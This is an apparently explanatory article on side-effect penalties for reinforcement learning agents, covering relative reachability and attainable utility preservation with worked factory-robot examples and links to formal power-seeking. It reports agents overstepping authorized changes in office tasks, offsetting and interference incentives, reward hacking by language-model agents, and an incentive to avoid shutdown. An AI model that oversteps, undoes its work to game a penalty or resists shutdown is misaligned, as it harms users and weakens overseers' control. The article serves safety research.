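# One learned estimate, two uses: impact penalties and formal power-seeking

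## Side effects and the value of being able to do things

In research on artificial agents, a side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not require and the reward does not account for. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the agent adjusts its behavior to collect more of it over time. Designers choose the reward, and a reward for finishing a job leaves out nearly everything else in the environment. Impact penalties are one family of remedies that don't require designers to list what the agent should protect. These methods estimate how well the agent could pursue goals it has not been given, and they subtract reward when an action changes that ability. Theorists who study power-seeking in artificial agents use the same estimates to measure power.

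### What a reward leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates side effects with a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but would also have to anticipate every other kind of damage, such as hitting the walls or shorting out an electrical socket. Amodei and colleagues attribute the damage to indifference. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimizes it may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. They also expect side effects to be bad on average, because the present state of a room may reflect what people want from it, and a disruption is then more likely to make it worse than better.

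*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a robotic factory assistant that breaks expensive equipment because its designers got the reward wrong. The designers fix the reward at once, but the robot then has to optimize the correct one in a factory where the equipment no longer works. On this view, specification is a repeated game in which the designers supply a reward, the robot acts, and the designers correct the reward. An early mistake is tolerable as long as the robot can still do the job properly in a later round.

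Forbidding all irreversible actions would make some tasks impossible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, note that an agent can avoid breaking the vase by taking a little longer, but cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. They therefore prefer a penalty, which a large enough task reward can outweigh, to a fixed constraint. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, point out that a penalty on change alone does not distinguish moving a box from wedging it irreversibly in a corner. The box may move the same distance in both cases, but wedging it limits what anyone can do with it afterwards.

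Hand-written prohibitions work in narrow settings, and most current practice relies on them. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues that they are unlikely to scale, because such lists are usually incomplete and more capable systems will be better at finding the gaps. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models as agents on 201 office tasks in email, calendars and ticket systems, with a list for each task of the changes the user had authorized. In 15.2% of 2,211 runs, the agent made a change outside that list, for instance by commenting on an internal incident ticket when the user had asked only for a reply to a customer. The figure was 12.8% among runs that met the goal, but it depends heavily on ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first and the goal check passes automatically. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful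 runs overstepped. An unauthorized change is not necessarily harmful, and the researchers could write complete lists only because they had built the tasks themselves.

### Optimal value, worked by hand

The standard model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. One of the actions, the no-op, does nothing for one time step. A policy $\pi$ picks an action in every state. Discounting multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, so distant rewards count for less.

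The optimal value of a state is the most discounted reward an agent could expect to collect from there if it pursued $R$ perfectly:

$$V^*_R(s) = \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ \pi\right]$$

Suppose a factory robot has to bring parts from a loading dock to a delivery bay, and a stamping press stands on the straight line between them. Driving straight takes one step but wrecks the press, while taking a side aisle avoids any harm and takes two steps. The press's controls face the bay and are one step from it. The robot can retrace its steps, but it cannot repair the press. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the delivery reward be 1 for every time step the robot spends in the bay and 0 elsewhere.

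A robot that stays in the bay forever collects $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The straight route from the dock reaches the bay one step later, so it is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The aisle takes two steps and is worth $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$. The optimal value at the dock is therefore 9, and the optimal policy wrecks the press to save one step. The designers could fix this by subtracting a little more than 0.1 from the reward for each step spent in the bay with a broken press, since a penalty of exactly 0.1 would make the two routes equal, with $9 \times (1 - 0.1) = 8.1$. They would then need similar fixes for the paint, the conveyor belt and the workers.

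The Q-function splits the same information up by action. It gives the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards:

$$Q^*_R(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*_R(s'), \qquad V^*_R(s) = \max_a Q^*_R(s,a)$$

AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, describes a Q-value as a measure of how well an agent can still meet its goal after making a particular move from a particular position. At the dock, driving straight has a Q-value of 9. Turning into the aisle and the no-op both have a Q-value of 8.1, the no-op because it delays the straight drive by a step.

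In these definitions, $R$ can be a reward function other than the one the robot is working for. Take a second reward function, which gives 1 for every time step the robot spends operating the working press. The robot has no instruction to operate the press, so this is an auxiliary reward, used only to measure what the robot could achieve.

| State | Optimal value, delivery | Optimal value, stamping |
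|---|---|---|
| At the dock, press intact | 9 | 7.29 |
| In the aisle, press intact | 9 | 8.1 |
| In the bay, press intact | 10 | 9 |
| At the controls, press intact | 9 | 10 |
| In the bay, press broken | 10 | 0 |

The two bay states have the same value for delivery, which is the indifference that Amodei and colleagues described, but their values for stamping differ by 9. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) interprets an optimal value as the agent's ability to achieve the goal that $R$ encodes. Turner and his co-authors also call it attainable utility. This ability can increase as well as decrease. The careful route through the aisle raises the stamping value from 7.29 to 8.1 and then to 9, only because it brings the robot closer to the controls. The size of a value means little by itself. A reward of 100 per step instead of 1 would multiply every stamping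 value by 100 and leave the best policy unchanged, so anyone who adds up values across goals has to put them on a common scale first.

On AXRP, Daniel Filan objected to measuring side effects by the robot's abilities. When a robot breaks a vase, he said, the loss seems to be the owner's, who can no longer put it on the table. Alex Turner agreed that convenience is a big part of the reason for measuring the robot's abilities, since its possible actions are easy to write down, unlike a person's. He added that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, then there is a limit to how much they can have lost. He did not claim that the robot's abilities always match its owner's. For example, a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner, which is worth nothing to the owner.

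### Reachability is an optimal value

Some goals consist simply in getting the world into a particular state. For these, Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$\mathrm{Reach}(x,y) = \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x,y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x,y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for reachability. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, the robot at the dock needs three steps to get to the controls of the working press, so their reachability is $0.9^3 = 0.729$. From the bay with a broken press the robot never gets there, $N$ is infinite, and the reachability is 0. If the only route succeeded half the time and otherwise failed for good, the reachability would be half as large. The number thus reflects both how surely and how quickly the agent can arrive. At $\gamma_r = 1$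 speed drops out, and what remains is the highest probability of ever arriving.

To see that this is an optimal value, pay the agent 1 at the moment it reaches $y$ and nothing before or after. A policy that arrives after $N$ steps collects $\gamma_r^N$, and the best policy collects the largest expected amount, which is the definition above. The recursion has the same form too:

$$\mathrm{Reach}(y,y) = 1, \qquad \mathrm{Reach}(x,y) = \gamma_r \max_a \sum_{z} T(z \mid x,a)\,\mathrm{Reach}(z,y) \quad \text{for } x \neq y$$

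The words "or after" matter because a robot at the controls can stay there and collect the reward again at every step, which is why the stamping value at the dock was 7.29, exactly ten times the reachability. Krakovna and colleagues therefore treat a reward of 1 for being in a state as equivalent to reachability only if the agent cannot reach that state again later in the same episode. In the experiments for *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues imitated reachability by clipping such Q-values to the range from 0 to 1. For the robot, this works if the cap applies at every step of the calculation. The value at the controls then stays at 1 and falls to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 over the three steps back to the dock. Capping only the final value of 7.29 would give 1, which doesn't reflect the distance.

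Reachability is therefore attainable utility for one special set of goals. Relative reachability penalizes the average loss across those goals, while attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes changes in value for any kind of auxiliary reward.

### Learning the values from experience

The calculations so far presuppose a complete map of the factory. An agent without one can estimate a Q-function from experience, most simply by Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$, it computes a target from the reward and its own current estimates, and moves the entry a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward that target:

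$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[R(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Suppose every entry starts at 0, $\alpha$ is one half, and the robot stays at the controls of the press. The entry for staying is 0.5 after one step and 0.975 after two, and it keeps rising toward the true value of 10. When the robot later visits the bay, the aisle and the dock, the updates pass this value back along the route. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the table converges to the optimal Q-function.

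A table is enough for environments with a few dozen states, but SafeLife, the game in which Turner and colleagues tested AUP at larger scale, has billions. There a neural network replaces the table, an approach called function approximation. The network takes an observation and outputs a number for each action, and training adjusts its weights to move the output for the chosen action toward the target. The network can estimate values for states that did not appear in training, because what it learns in one state carries over to others that look similar. Those estimates can be wrong, since a broken press may look very much like a working one.

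The training targets also contain the network's own earlier estimates, so errors feed into later training, and taking the maximum over actions tends to select overestimates. Gaps in experience are probably worse for an impact penalty. A robot that never operated the press during training has never received a stamping reward, so its network may put the stamping value near 0 whether or not the press works. The penalty would then register no loss if the robot wrecked the press. Turner and colleagues call the learned Q-function a "stand-in" for the optimal one. In their SafeLife experiments, the more complex auxiliary rewards were harder to learn, and they presume the resulting Q-functions were poor.

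Optimal values averaged over many goals measure an agent's general ability, and Turner and colleagues base their formal definition of power on that average. A penalty computed from a learned estimate of these values can hold the agent's ability steady, but an agent that maximized the same estimate could increase its ability.

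## Relative reachability: penalizing lost access to states

Krakovna and colleagues build an impact penalty from two parts that designers can choose separately. One is the baseline, which here is a state to compare the current state with. The other is a deviation measure $d$, a number for how far the current state falls short of the baseline. At every step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

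where $r$ is the task reward, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

### One vase or a hundred

The plainest deviation measure is unreachability, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - \mathrm{Reach}(s_t, s'_t)$$

There is a decent argument for penalizing lost access to states. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that keeping the initial state reachable limits how far the optimal value of the designers' true reward can fall. Roughly, an agent that can return to where it started has lost only the time it takes to get back.

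The measure can't distinguish more damage from less once the agent does something irreversible. Reachability drops to 0 and the penalty rises to 1, its maximum, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. If the starting state is the baseline, an agent that has broken one vase has no further reason to avoid breaking the other ninety-nine. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* makes the same point with an omelette. Because the recipe requires broken eggs, setting the kitchen on fire adds nothing to the penalty.

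Relative reachability compares access to every state instead of just one:

$$d_{RR} = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \frac{\max\big(\mathrm{Reach}(s'_t, y) - \mathrm{Reach}(s_t, y),\; 0\big)}{|\mathcal{S}|}$$

For each state $y$, the first term inside the brackets measures how surely and quickly the agent could reach $y$ from the baseline, and the second measures the same from its current state. The difference is positive if the agent has lost access to $y$. Taking the maximum with 0 discards gains, so new access to one state cannot offset lost access to another. This makes the penalty decrease-only, which affects whether an agent disables its off-switch. Dividing by the number of states $|\mathcal{S}|$ gives an average between 0 and 1.

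In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues consider a room with two vases, which has four states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Suppose first that $\gamma_r = 1$, so the number of steps needed to reach a state doesn't matter. The agent can reach all four states from the intact room. After breaking the first vase it can reach only two, so the penalty relative to the intact room is 1/2. Breaking both leaves one reachable state and a penalty of 3/4. With discounting, the penalty for breaking the first vase is $(1+\gamma_r)/4$, or 0.475 at $\gamma_r = 0.9$. This is slightly less than 1/2 because one of the two lost states was already a step away.

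The penalty has a weakness when there are more vases, because each broken vase adds only half as much to it as the one before. A room with $n$ vases has $2^n$ states, and each broken vase halves the number that the agent can still reach, so the penalty for breaking $k$ vases is $1 - 2^{-k}$. Breaking one vase gives a penalty of 0.5, and breaking a hundred gives almost exactly 1, which is only twice as much. Unequal weights on the states can fix this. If the hundred states in which exactly one vase survives had equal weight and all other states had none, the penalty would rise by 1/100 per broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback, for the more general reason that people value access to some states much more than to others.

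### What to compare with

The starting state is an obvious baseline, and it works as long as only the agent changes the environment. In the Sushi gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. Eating the dish is irreversible, so the agent loses access to every state that contains the dish, and the penalty rises even though the agent did nothing to cause it. The agent can keep the penalty down by taking the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

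The inaction baseline, which is the state the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode, removes that incentive. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the meal adds nothing to the penalty. But this baseline causes a problem when the agent's task is to prevent something. In the Vase gridworld, a vase travels along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so states with a broken vase are closer to the baseline than to the room in which the agent has just saved the vase. A discounted penalty counts this extra distance at every step. The agent can avoid further penalties by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Undoing its own work to get closer to the baseline in this way is called offsetting.

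For the 2019 revision of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues adopted Turner and colleagues' stepwise inaction baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. With this baseline, the agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing it later. In the factory example, the robot can be in four places and the press either works or does not, which makes eight states. Driving straight through the press loses the four states with a working press, while a no-op at the dock loses none, so at $\gamma_r = 1$ the drive incurs a single penalty of $0.5\beta$. The straight route was worth 9 and the aisle 8.1, so any $\beta$ above 1.8 sends the robot through the aisle.

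A comparison one step after the action misses delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that last step. The remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what follows if the agent does nothing from some state onward. The method runs one rollout from the current state and one from the baseline state, and replaces each reachability in the formula with a discounted average along the rollout:

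$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, \mathrm{Reach}(s^{(k)}, x)$$

Here $s^{(k)}$ is the state after $k$ no-ops from $s$. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a belt where it will break two steps later, and $x$ is a state with an intact vase. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the agent can still rescue the vase at $k=0$ and $k=1$, so the rollout value is $(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma) = 1-\gamma^2$, compared with 1 if the vase had stayed on the table. The loss is $\gamma^2$, or 0.81 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Turner and colleagues compared rollouts at a single later time step, which is simpler but leaves out anything that happens after that step.

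### The Sushi, Vase and Box experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations with a tabular Q-learning agent. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes, with random exploration falling to zero over the first 9,000, and they averaged the results over 20 random seeds. Besides Sushi and Vase, they used the Box gridworld, in which a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right. The agent can then push it back, but ends up on the other side of the box and cannot restore the exact starting state. Both moves are therefore irreversible, and unreachability is 1 for both.

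| Penalty | Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Unreachability | Inaction | Pass | Pass only if undiscounted | Fail |
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Pass | Pass only if undiscounted and decrease-only | Pass |
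| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Unreachability passes Sushi with the starting-state baseline only because the agent can't restore the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1 and doesn't affect its behavior. The undiscounted, decrease-only version of relative reachability avoids offsetting in Vase because taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent has no penalty to escape. The AUP measure, which the group also tested, passed all three gridworlds with the stepwise baseline.

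On a scale where 1 is the desired behavior, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on Sushi, 0.98 on Vase and 0 on Box. So Sushi and Vase mostly test whether a penalty causes bad behavior, and Box is the only gridworld where a penalty had damage to prevent.

The way $\beta$ was chosen also makes the results look better than they otherwise would. For each penalty and gridworld, the researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best performance over the last 100 episodes. Performance here is a separate score that reflects what the designers want and that the agent never observes. A designer who had such a score for a real task could use it as the reward. The experiments therefore show that a good weight exists in these gridworlds, but not that a designer could find it without that score. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers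 to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that the useful range of weights may be very narrow. A cautious designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it in fixed steps could skip that range, going from an agent that does nothing to one that causes damage.

### When doing nothing is a bad comparison

The stepwise baseline passed every test in 2019, but the following year Victoria Krakovna and her co-authors recommended against it. The counterexample in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* is an agent that has to leave a house to go to a store. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout registers the broken vase when the agent opens the door, but the agent gets that penalty whether or not it closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent gets no credit for closing the door. *Tradeoff between desirable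 properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, which Krakovna posted as Vika (2020), adds the example of a car that has accelerated toward a red light with a pedestrian crossing. Doing nothing now means driving on, so the agent has no incentive to brake and would probably be penalized for stopping.

In both cases, offsetting would undo the agent's own earlier action. Whether the agent should do so depends on whether the effect is part of the task. The task is to take the vase off the belt, so the vase should stay off, but opening the door is only a means of getting to the store, so the agent should close it again. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* returns to the inaction baseline that starts at the beginning of the episode. It relies on the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting, by rewarding the agent in every state where the vase is safe instead of once for the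 rescue. Flo, who summarized Krakovna's post for the Alignment Newsletter, mentions an alternative for tasks with sparse rewards, which is to restart the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward.

Lindner and colleagues don't think the state-based reward solves offsetting, for three reasons. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects after the task is complete. Many tasks have no state that marks completion. An agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing also has a reason to avoid being shut down. They conclude that offsetting remains unsolved, which seems right because every proposal so far requires someone to specify which effects belong to the task.

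Other objections apply to inaction itself. On a highway, doing nothing leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed that when a car is on a winding road, the default outcome is always a wreck, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee on the seats. Rollouts have a similar flaw. If an agent jumps, the simulation freezes it in mid-air, so it cannot land properly. Lindner and colleagues also consider chaotic environments, where any action changes countless details. The agent then loses access to many exact states whenever it acts, and a penalty strong enough to matter will keep it from acting at all. Designers still use the stepwise baseline, for example in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025).

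### Learning reachability, and what it costs

The gridworld agents had no map from which to compute reachability, so they built one from experience. The estimate of $\mathrm{Reach}(x,y)$ starts at 1 if $x$ and $y$ are the same state and at 0 otherwise. When the agent moves from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, it looks at every state $x$ from which it knows a way to $s_t$, and every state $y$ to which it knows a way from $s_{t+1}$. The new step may complete a shorter path between them:

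$$\mathrm{Reach}(x,y) \leftarrow \max\big(\mathrm{Reach}(x,y),\; \mathrm{Reach}(x,s_t)\cdot\gamma_r\cdot\mathrm{Reach}(s_{t+1},y)\big)$$

Suppose the factory robot has driven from the dock through the aisle to the bay and now steps to the controls for the first time. That one step sets the reachability of the controls to 0.9 from the bay, 0.81 from the aisle and 0.729 from the dock. The rule learns faster than ordinary Q-learning, which would need more visits to update the earlier states. But it assumes a deterministic environment, because it treats a step that worked once as one that always works. The agents also had a perfect model of what each no-op would do.

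The table needs an entry for every ordered pair of states. A grid of 100 squares with ten breakable objects has $100 \times 2^{10} = 102{,}400$ states and therefore about 10.5 billion pairs. Each additional object doubles the number of states and quadruples the number of pairs, and a single transition can change a large share of the entries. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact method is intractable beyond gridworlds.

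The paper proposes averaging over a set of representative states instead of all of them. For large environments, it also defines a softer version of reachability that gives the agent partial credit, $e^{-\delta}$, for reaching a state at distance $\delta$ from the target. The penalty then depends on how distance is measured. If a room with a broken vase is very close to the same room with an intact one, the penalty for breaking the vase almost disappears.

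### Sampling future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* contains the first serious attempt at a scalable version. It replaces the penalty with a reward for being able to do an unknown later task in the same environment. Each possible task $i$ is to reach one goal state, and all goal states are equally likely. If the goal is $n$ steps away, the task's optimal value is $\gamma^{n}$, which is again the reachability of the goal state.

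An agent rewarded only for future tasks interferes. The paper's smallest example has two states, and doing nothing moves the agent permanently from the first to the second. The agent will stay in the first state unless tasks in the second are at least $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as likely as tasks in the first, which is ten times at $\gamma = 0.9$.

The remedy is a hypothetical reference agent that starts from wherever doing nothing would have led. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both have reached the goal. If they need $n$ and $n'$ steps in a deterministic environment, the credit is $\min(\gamma^{n}, \gamma^{n'})$. The corresponding term in relative reachability is

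$$\max(0,\, \gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{n}) = \gamma^{n'} - \min(\gamma^{n}, \gamma^{n'})$$

The agent cannot influence $\gamma^{n'}$, so maximizing the credit is the same as minimizing the penalty. The proof that this removes interference covers only deterministic environments. If a person knocks over a vase in 10% of visits, the right comparison is with what that person was going to do on this visit, which nobody can know outside a simulator.

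The practical gain is that a neural network can estimate the values. The researchers used a universal value function approximator, a network that estimates the value of pursuing a given goal from a given state. Their small network had 30 hidden units on each side and learned from ten sampled goals at a time. They compared it with exact computation on gridworlds that included Soko-coin, a puzzle in which the agent collects coins and can reach them sooner by wedging boxes against walls.

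| Side effects per episode | No penalty | Exact future-task reward | Learned approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the shortest path | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Soko-coin, two boxes | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Soko-coin, three boxes | 3 | Out of memory | 1.04 |

The exact method could not handle three boxes and three coins. The approximation could, and it prevented about two thirds of the side effects, which is useful but well short of reliable. The researchers chose the penalty weight more fairly this time. They took the largest one that still let the agent earn its full task reward, or 90% of it for the learned version, so they did not need to look at the side effects to choose it. *Be Considerate* (2021) extends the idea to what other agents could do afterwards, which partly answers the objection that the robot's own abilities are the wrong thing to protect.

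### Better estimators, still unused for penalties

Methods for estimating reachability have improved a lot since 2020, mostly in research on agents that learn to reach arbitrary goals. Many of them learn the number of steps from one state to another, which gives the same information as $\gamma_r^N$ in a deterministic environment. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves that this number is a quasimetric, meaning a distance that can differ by direction. Wrecking the press takes one step and restoring it takes infinitely many, so no symmetric distance can represent both. One-way changes like this matter most for a side-effect penalty, so an estimator that measures how similar two states look is unsuitable.

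*Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) learns these one-way distances from recorded data, including data from environments with chance events. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) expresses the Q-function for each goal as such a distance. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026) introduces the newest method, which matches or beats earlier quasimetric methods on OGBench, a standard set of goal-reaching tasks. A network like these could replace the table of all pairs, and a sample of goals could replace the full average. But these methods are designed for reaching goals. A penalty needs the difference between two estimates, often for states one action apart, and an error too small to keep an agent from reaching its goal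 could easily be larger than that difference.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models on text versions of the Box puzzle and eight other old gridworlds, without telling them the goal or any safety rule. On the Box puzzle, which they call Sokoban, the models scored between 32 and 42 on the visible reward and between 23 and 35 on the hidden one, each out of roughly 45. The models played without an impact penalty, though relative reachability would still be easy to compute in a puzzle this small.

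Outside such puzzles, the agent's limited view of its environment adds to the difficulty posed by the number of states. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous* (2025) points out that existing impact measures, including relative reachability, require the agent to observe the state of its environment. An agent that works through email and a ticket system sees only a few messages at a time, so it could not tell which state it is in, let alone which states it can no longer reach.

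## Attainable utility preservation with random rewards

In attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer supplies a finite list of auxiliary reward functions, called the auxiliary set, and the agent loses reward when an action changes how well it could pursue them. AUP does not need a table of every pair of states. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues used auxiliary reward functions with random values, which held no information about what the designers wanted to protect, and the agents still mostly avoided side effects.

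### The distance between acting and doing nothing

Each auxiliary reward $R_i$ in the set $\mathcal{R}$ has its own Q-function. The penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ compares these Q-values with those of the no-op, written $\varnothing$:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{R}|} \big|\,Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

Each action can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its Q-values, one for each auxiliary reward. The penalty is the $L_1$ distance between the action's point and the no-op's point. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates.

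The factory robot gives a small example. Keep the stamping reward as one auxiliary reward, and add another that pays 1 for every step the robot spends at the loading dock. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot's options at the dock look like this:

| Action at the dock | Q-value, dock reward | Q-value, stamping | Distance from the no-op |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 10 | 6.561 | 0 |
| Turn into the aisle | 9.1 | 7.29 | 1.629 |
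| Drive straight, wrecking the press | 9.1 | 0 | 7.461 |

Turning into the aisle moves the robot away from the dock and closer to the controls. Both changes add to the penalty because it uses the absolute value of each difference.

Because the size of an optimal value is arbitrary, Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by a scale term, and a weight $\lambda$ sets how much the result counts against the task reward $R$:

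$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{R}|} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing), \qquad R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

At the dock the scale is 16.561, so the scaled penalty is 0.45 for driving straight and 0.10 for turning into the aisle. The step from the aisle to the bay adds 0.05 after discounting. Before the penalty, the straight route is worth 9 and the aisle route 8.1, so the robot takes the aisle once $\lambda$ is above roughly 3. Doubling the delivery reward would double the $\lambda$ required.

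Dividing by this scale term cancels the effect of multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by a constant, but not the effect of adding a constant to them. Suppose the designer adds 1 to both auxiliary rewards at every step. Every Q-value rises by 10 and the distances stay the same, but the scale grows from 16.561 to 36.561, so the penalty falls by more than half. Turner and colleagues mention an alternative that avoids this problem, which is to divide by the penalty of some mild action. In their experiments they used the sum, with all auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1.

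They interpret $\lambda$ loosely as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be. On AXRP, Turner worried that competition would pressure each firm to set $\lambda$ to allow its agents a little more impact, and he expected somebody to go too far. He also pointed out that some environments lack a no-op to compare with. For example, an agent moving down a branching tree cannot stand still, and each step closes off some branches.

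### Learning the Q-functions together

The agent can learn everything it needs with ordinary Q-learning. It keeps one Q-table for each auxiliary reward and one for $R_{\text{AUP}}$, and it chooses actions using the $R_{\text{AUP}}$ table. After each step, it updates every table using that table's own reward.

The target for an auxiliary table uses the best next action for that auxiliary reward, whatever the agent actually does next. While delivering parts, the robot can therefore learn how well it could operate the press, as long as it has sometimes tried the controls. The agent's own table uses $R_{\text{AUP}}$ as its reward, which the agent computes from the current auxiliary tables, so the reward for the same action keeps changing while those tables are still wrong.

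Turner and colleagues prove that this process converges. Under the usual conditions for Q-learning, each auxiliary table converges to its optimal Q-function. The penalty therefore converges, then $R_{\text{AUP}}$, and finally the agent's own Q-table. The proof also requires the scale term to converge to a positive value.

In a large world, storing Q-values takes much less memory than storing reachabilities. With 30 auxiliary rewards and five actions, the agent stores 155 Q-values per state, so the grid of 102,400 states that needed 10.5 billion reachabilities would need about 16 million Q-values. A reachability table has fewer entries only when there are fewer than 155 states.

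An agent that learns this way also has to do damage first, because it can only learn the effect of wedging a crate by wedging one. In the experiments, the agents acted at random for 4,000 episodes, then took a random action a fifth of the time for 2,000 more. Turner and colleagues leave safe exploration to other methods and study what the agent does once it has learned.

### Why random rewards might protect the right one

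The designers want the agent to stay able to pursue the correct reward, which they have not managed to write down. Preserving its ability to pursue unrelated goals helps only if optimal values are correlated across goals, so that an action that hurts one tends to hurt others. Turner and colleagues appeal to everyday experience, such as that someone who goes hiking also can't reach the airport as quickly. On AXRP, Turner added that an agent that dies can pursue neither of two goals, and one that becomes faster can probably pursue both better. But he said he had no formal explanation in 2019 and started his work on power to find one.

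A rough calculation for the factory shows where the correlation could come from. If each of its eight states has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, and the robot is so patient that distance doesn't matter, its best policy is to go to the most rewarding state it can reach and stay there. Wrecking the press closes off four of the eight states, so it lowers the value of a random reward with probability 1/2. If the correct reward is also of this kind, wrecking the press is just as likely to lower its value. Together, the auxiliary rewards measure how much of the factory an action closes off, so none of them has to resemble the correct reward.

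If an action closes off a share $f$ of the states, the chance that $k$ random rewards all miss the loss is $(1-f)^k$. With five rewards, the chance of missing the wrecked press is 1 in 32, but the chance of missing the loss of 1% of the states is 95%.

Breaking a vase halves the number of reachable states in any room, but the resulting penalty depends on how many states remain. The best of $n$ random rewards averages $n/(n+1)$. Going from eight states to four lowers this average from 0.89 to 0.8, a loss of 10%, while going from 1,000 to 500 lowers it by only 0.1%. In a large world the robot can nearly always reach another state with almost as high a reward, so the penalty for breaking the vase nearly vanishes. Discounting reduces this problem because only nearby states then matter much, but completely random rewards still look like a poor choice for large environments.

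Turner suggested on AXRP that auxiliary rewards should have the same format as the task reward. If the task reward depends on objects, the auxiliary rewards should too, rather than on the position of every molecule. This would help AUP handle a large world. *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner's post about the experiments, raises a different objection. When a robot handles nearby objects, its side effects usually change what it can do. But if an agent's actions cause harm on the other side of the world, its own abilities may not change, and Turner thought AUP would have trouble with such cases.

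### One formula for both penalties

Krakovna and colleagues wrote relative reachability and AUP as two cases of what they call a value-difference measure:

$$d_{VD}(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

Here $x$ ranges over sources of value, $V_x(s)$ is the value of state $s$ according to $x$, and $w_x$ is a weight. The function $f$ determines which differences count. With $f(d) = \max(d, 0)$ the measure counts only losses, and with $f(d) = |d|$ it counts all changes.

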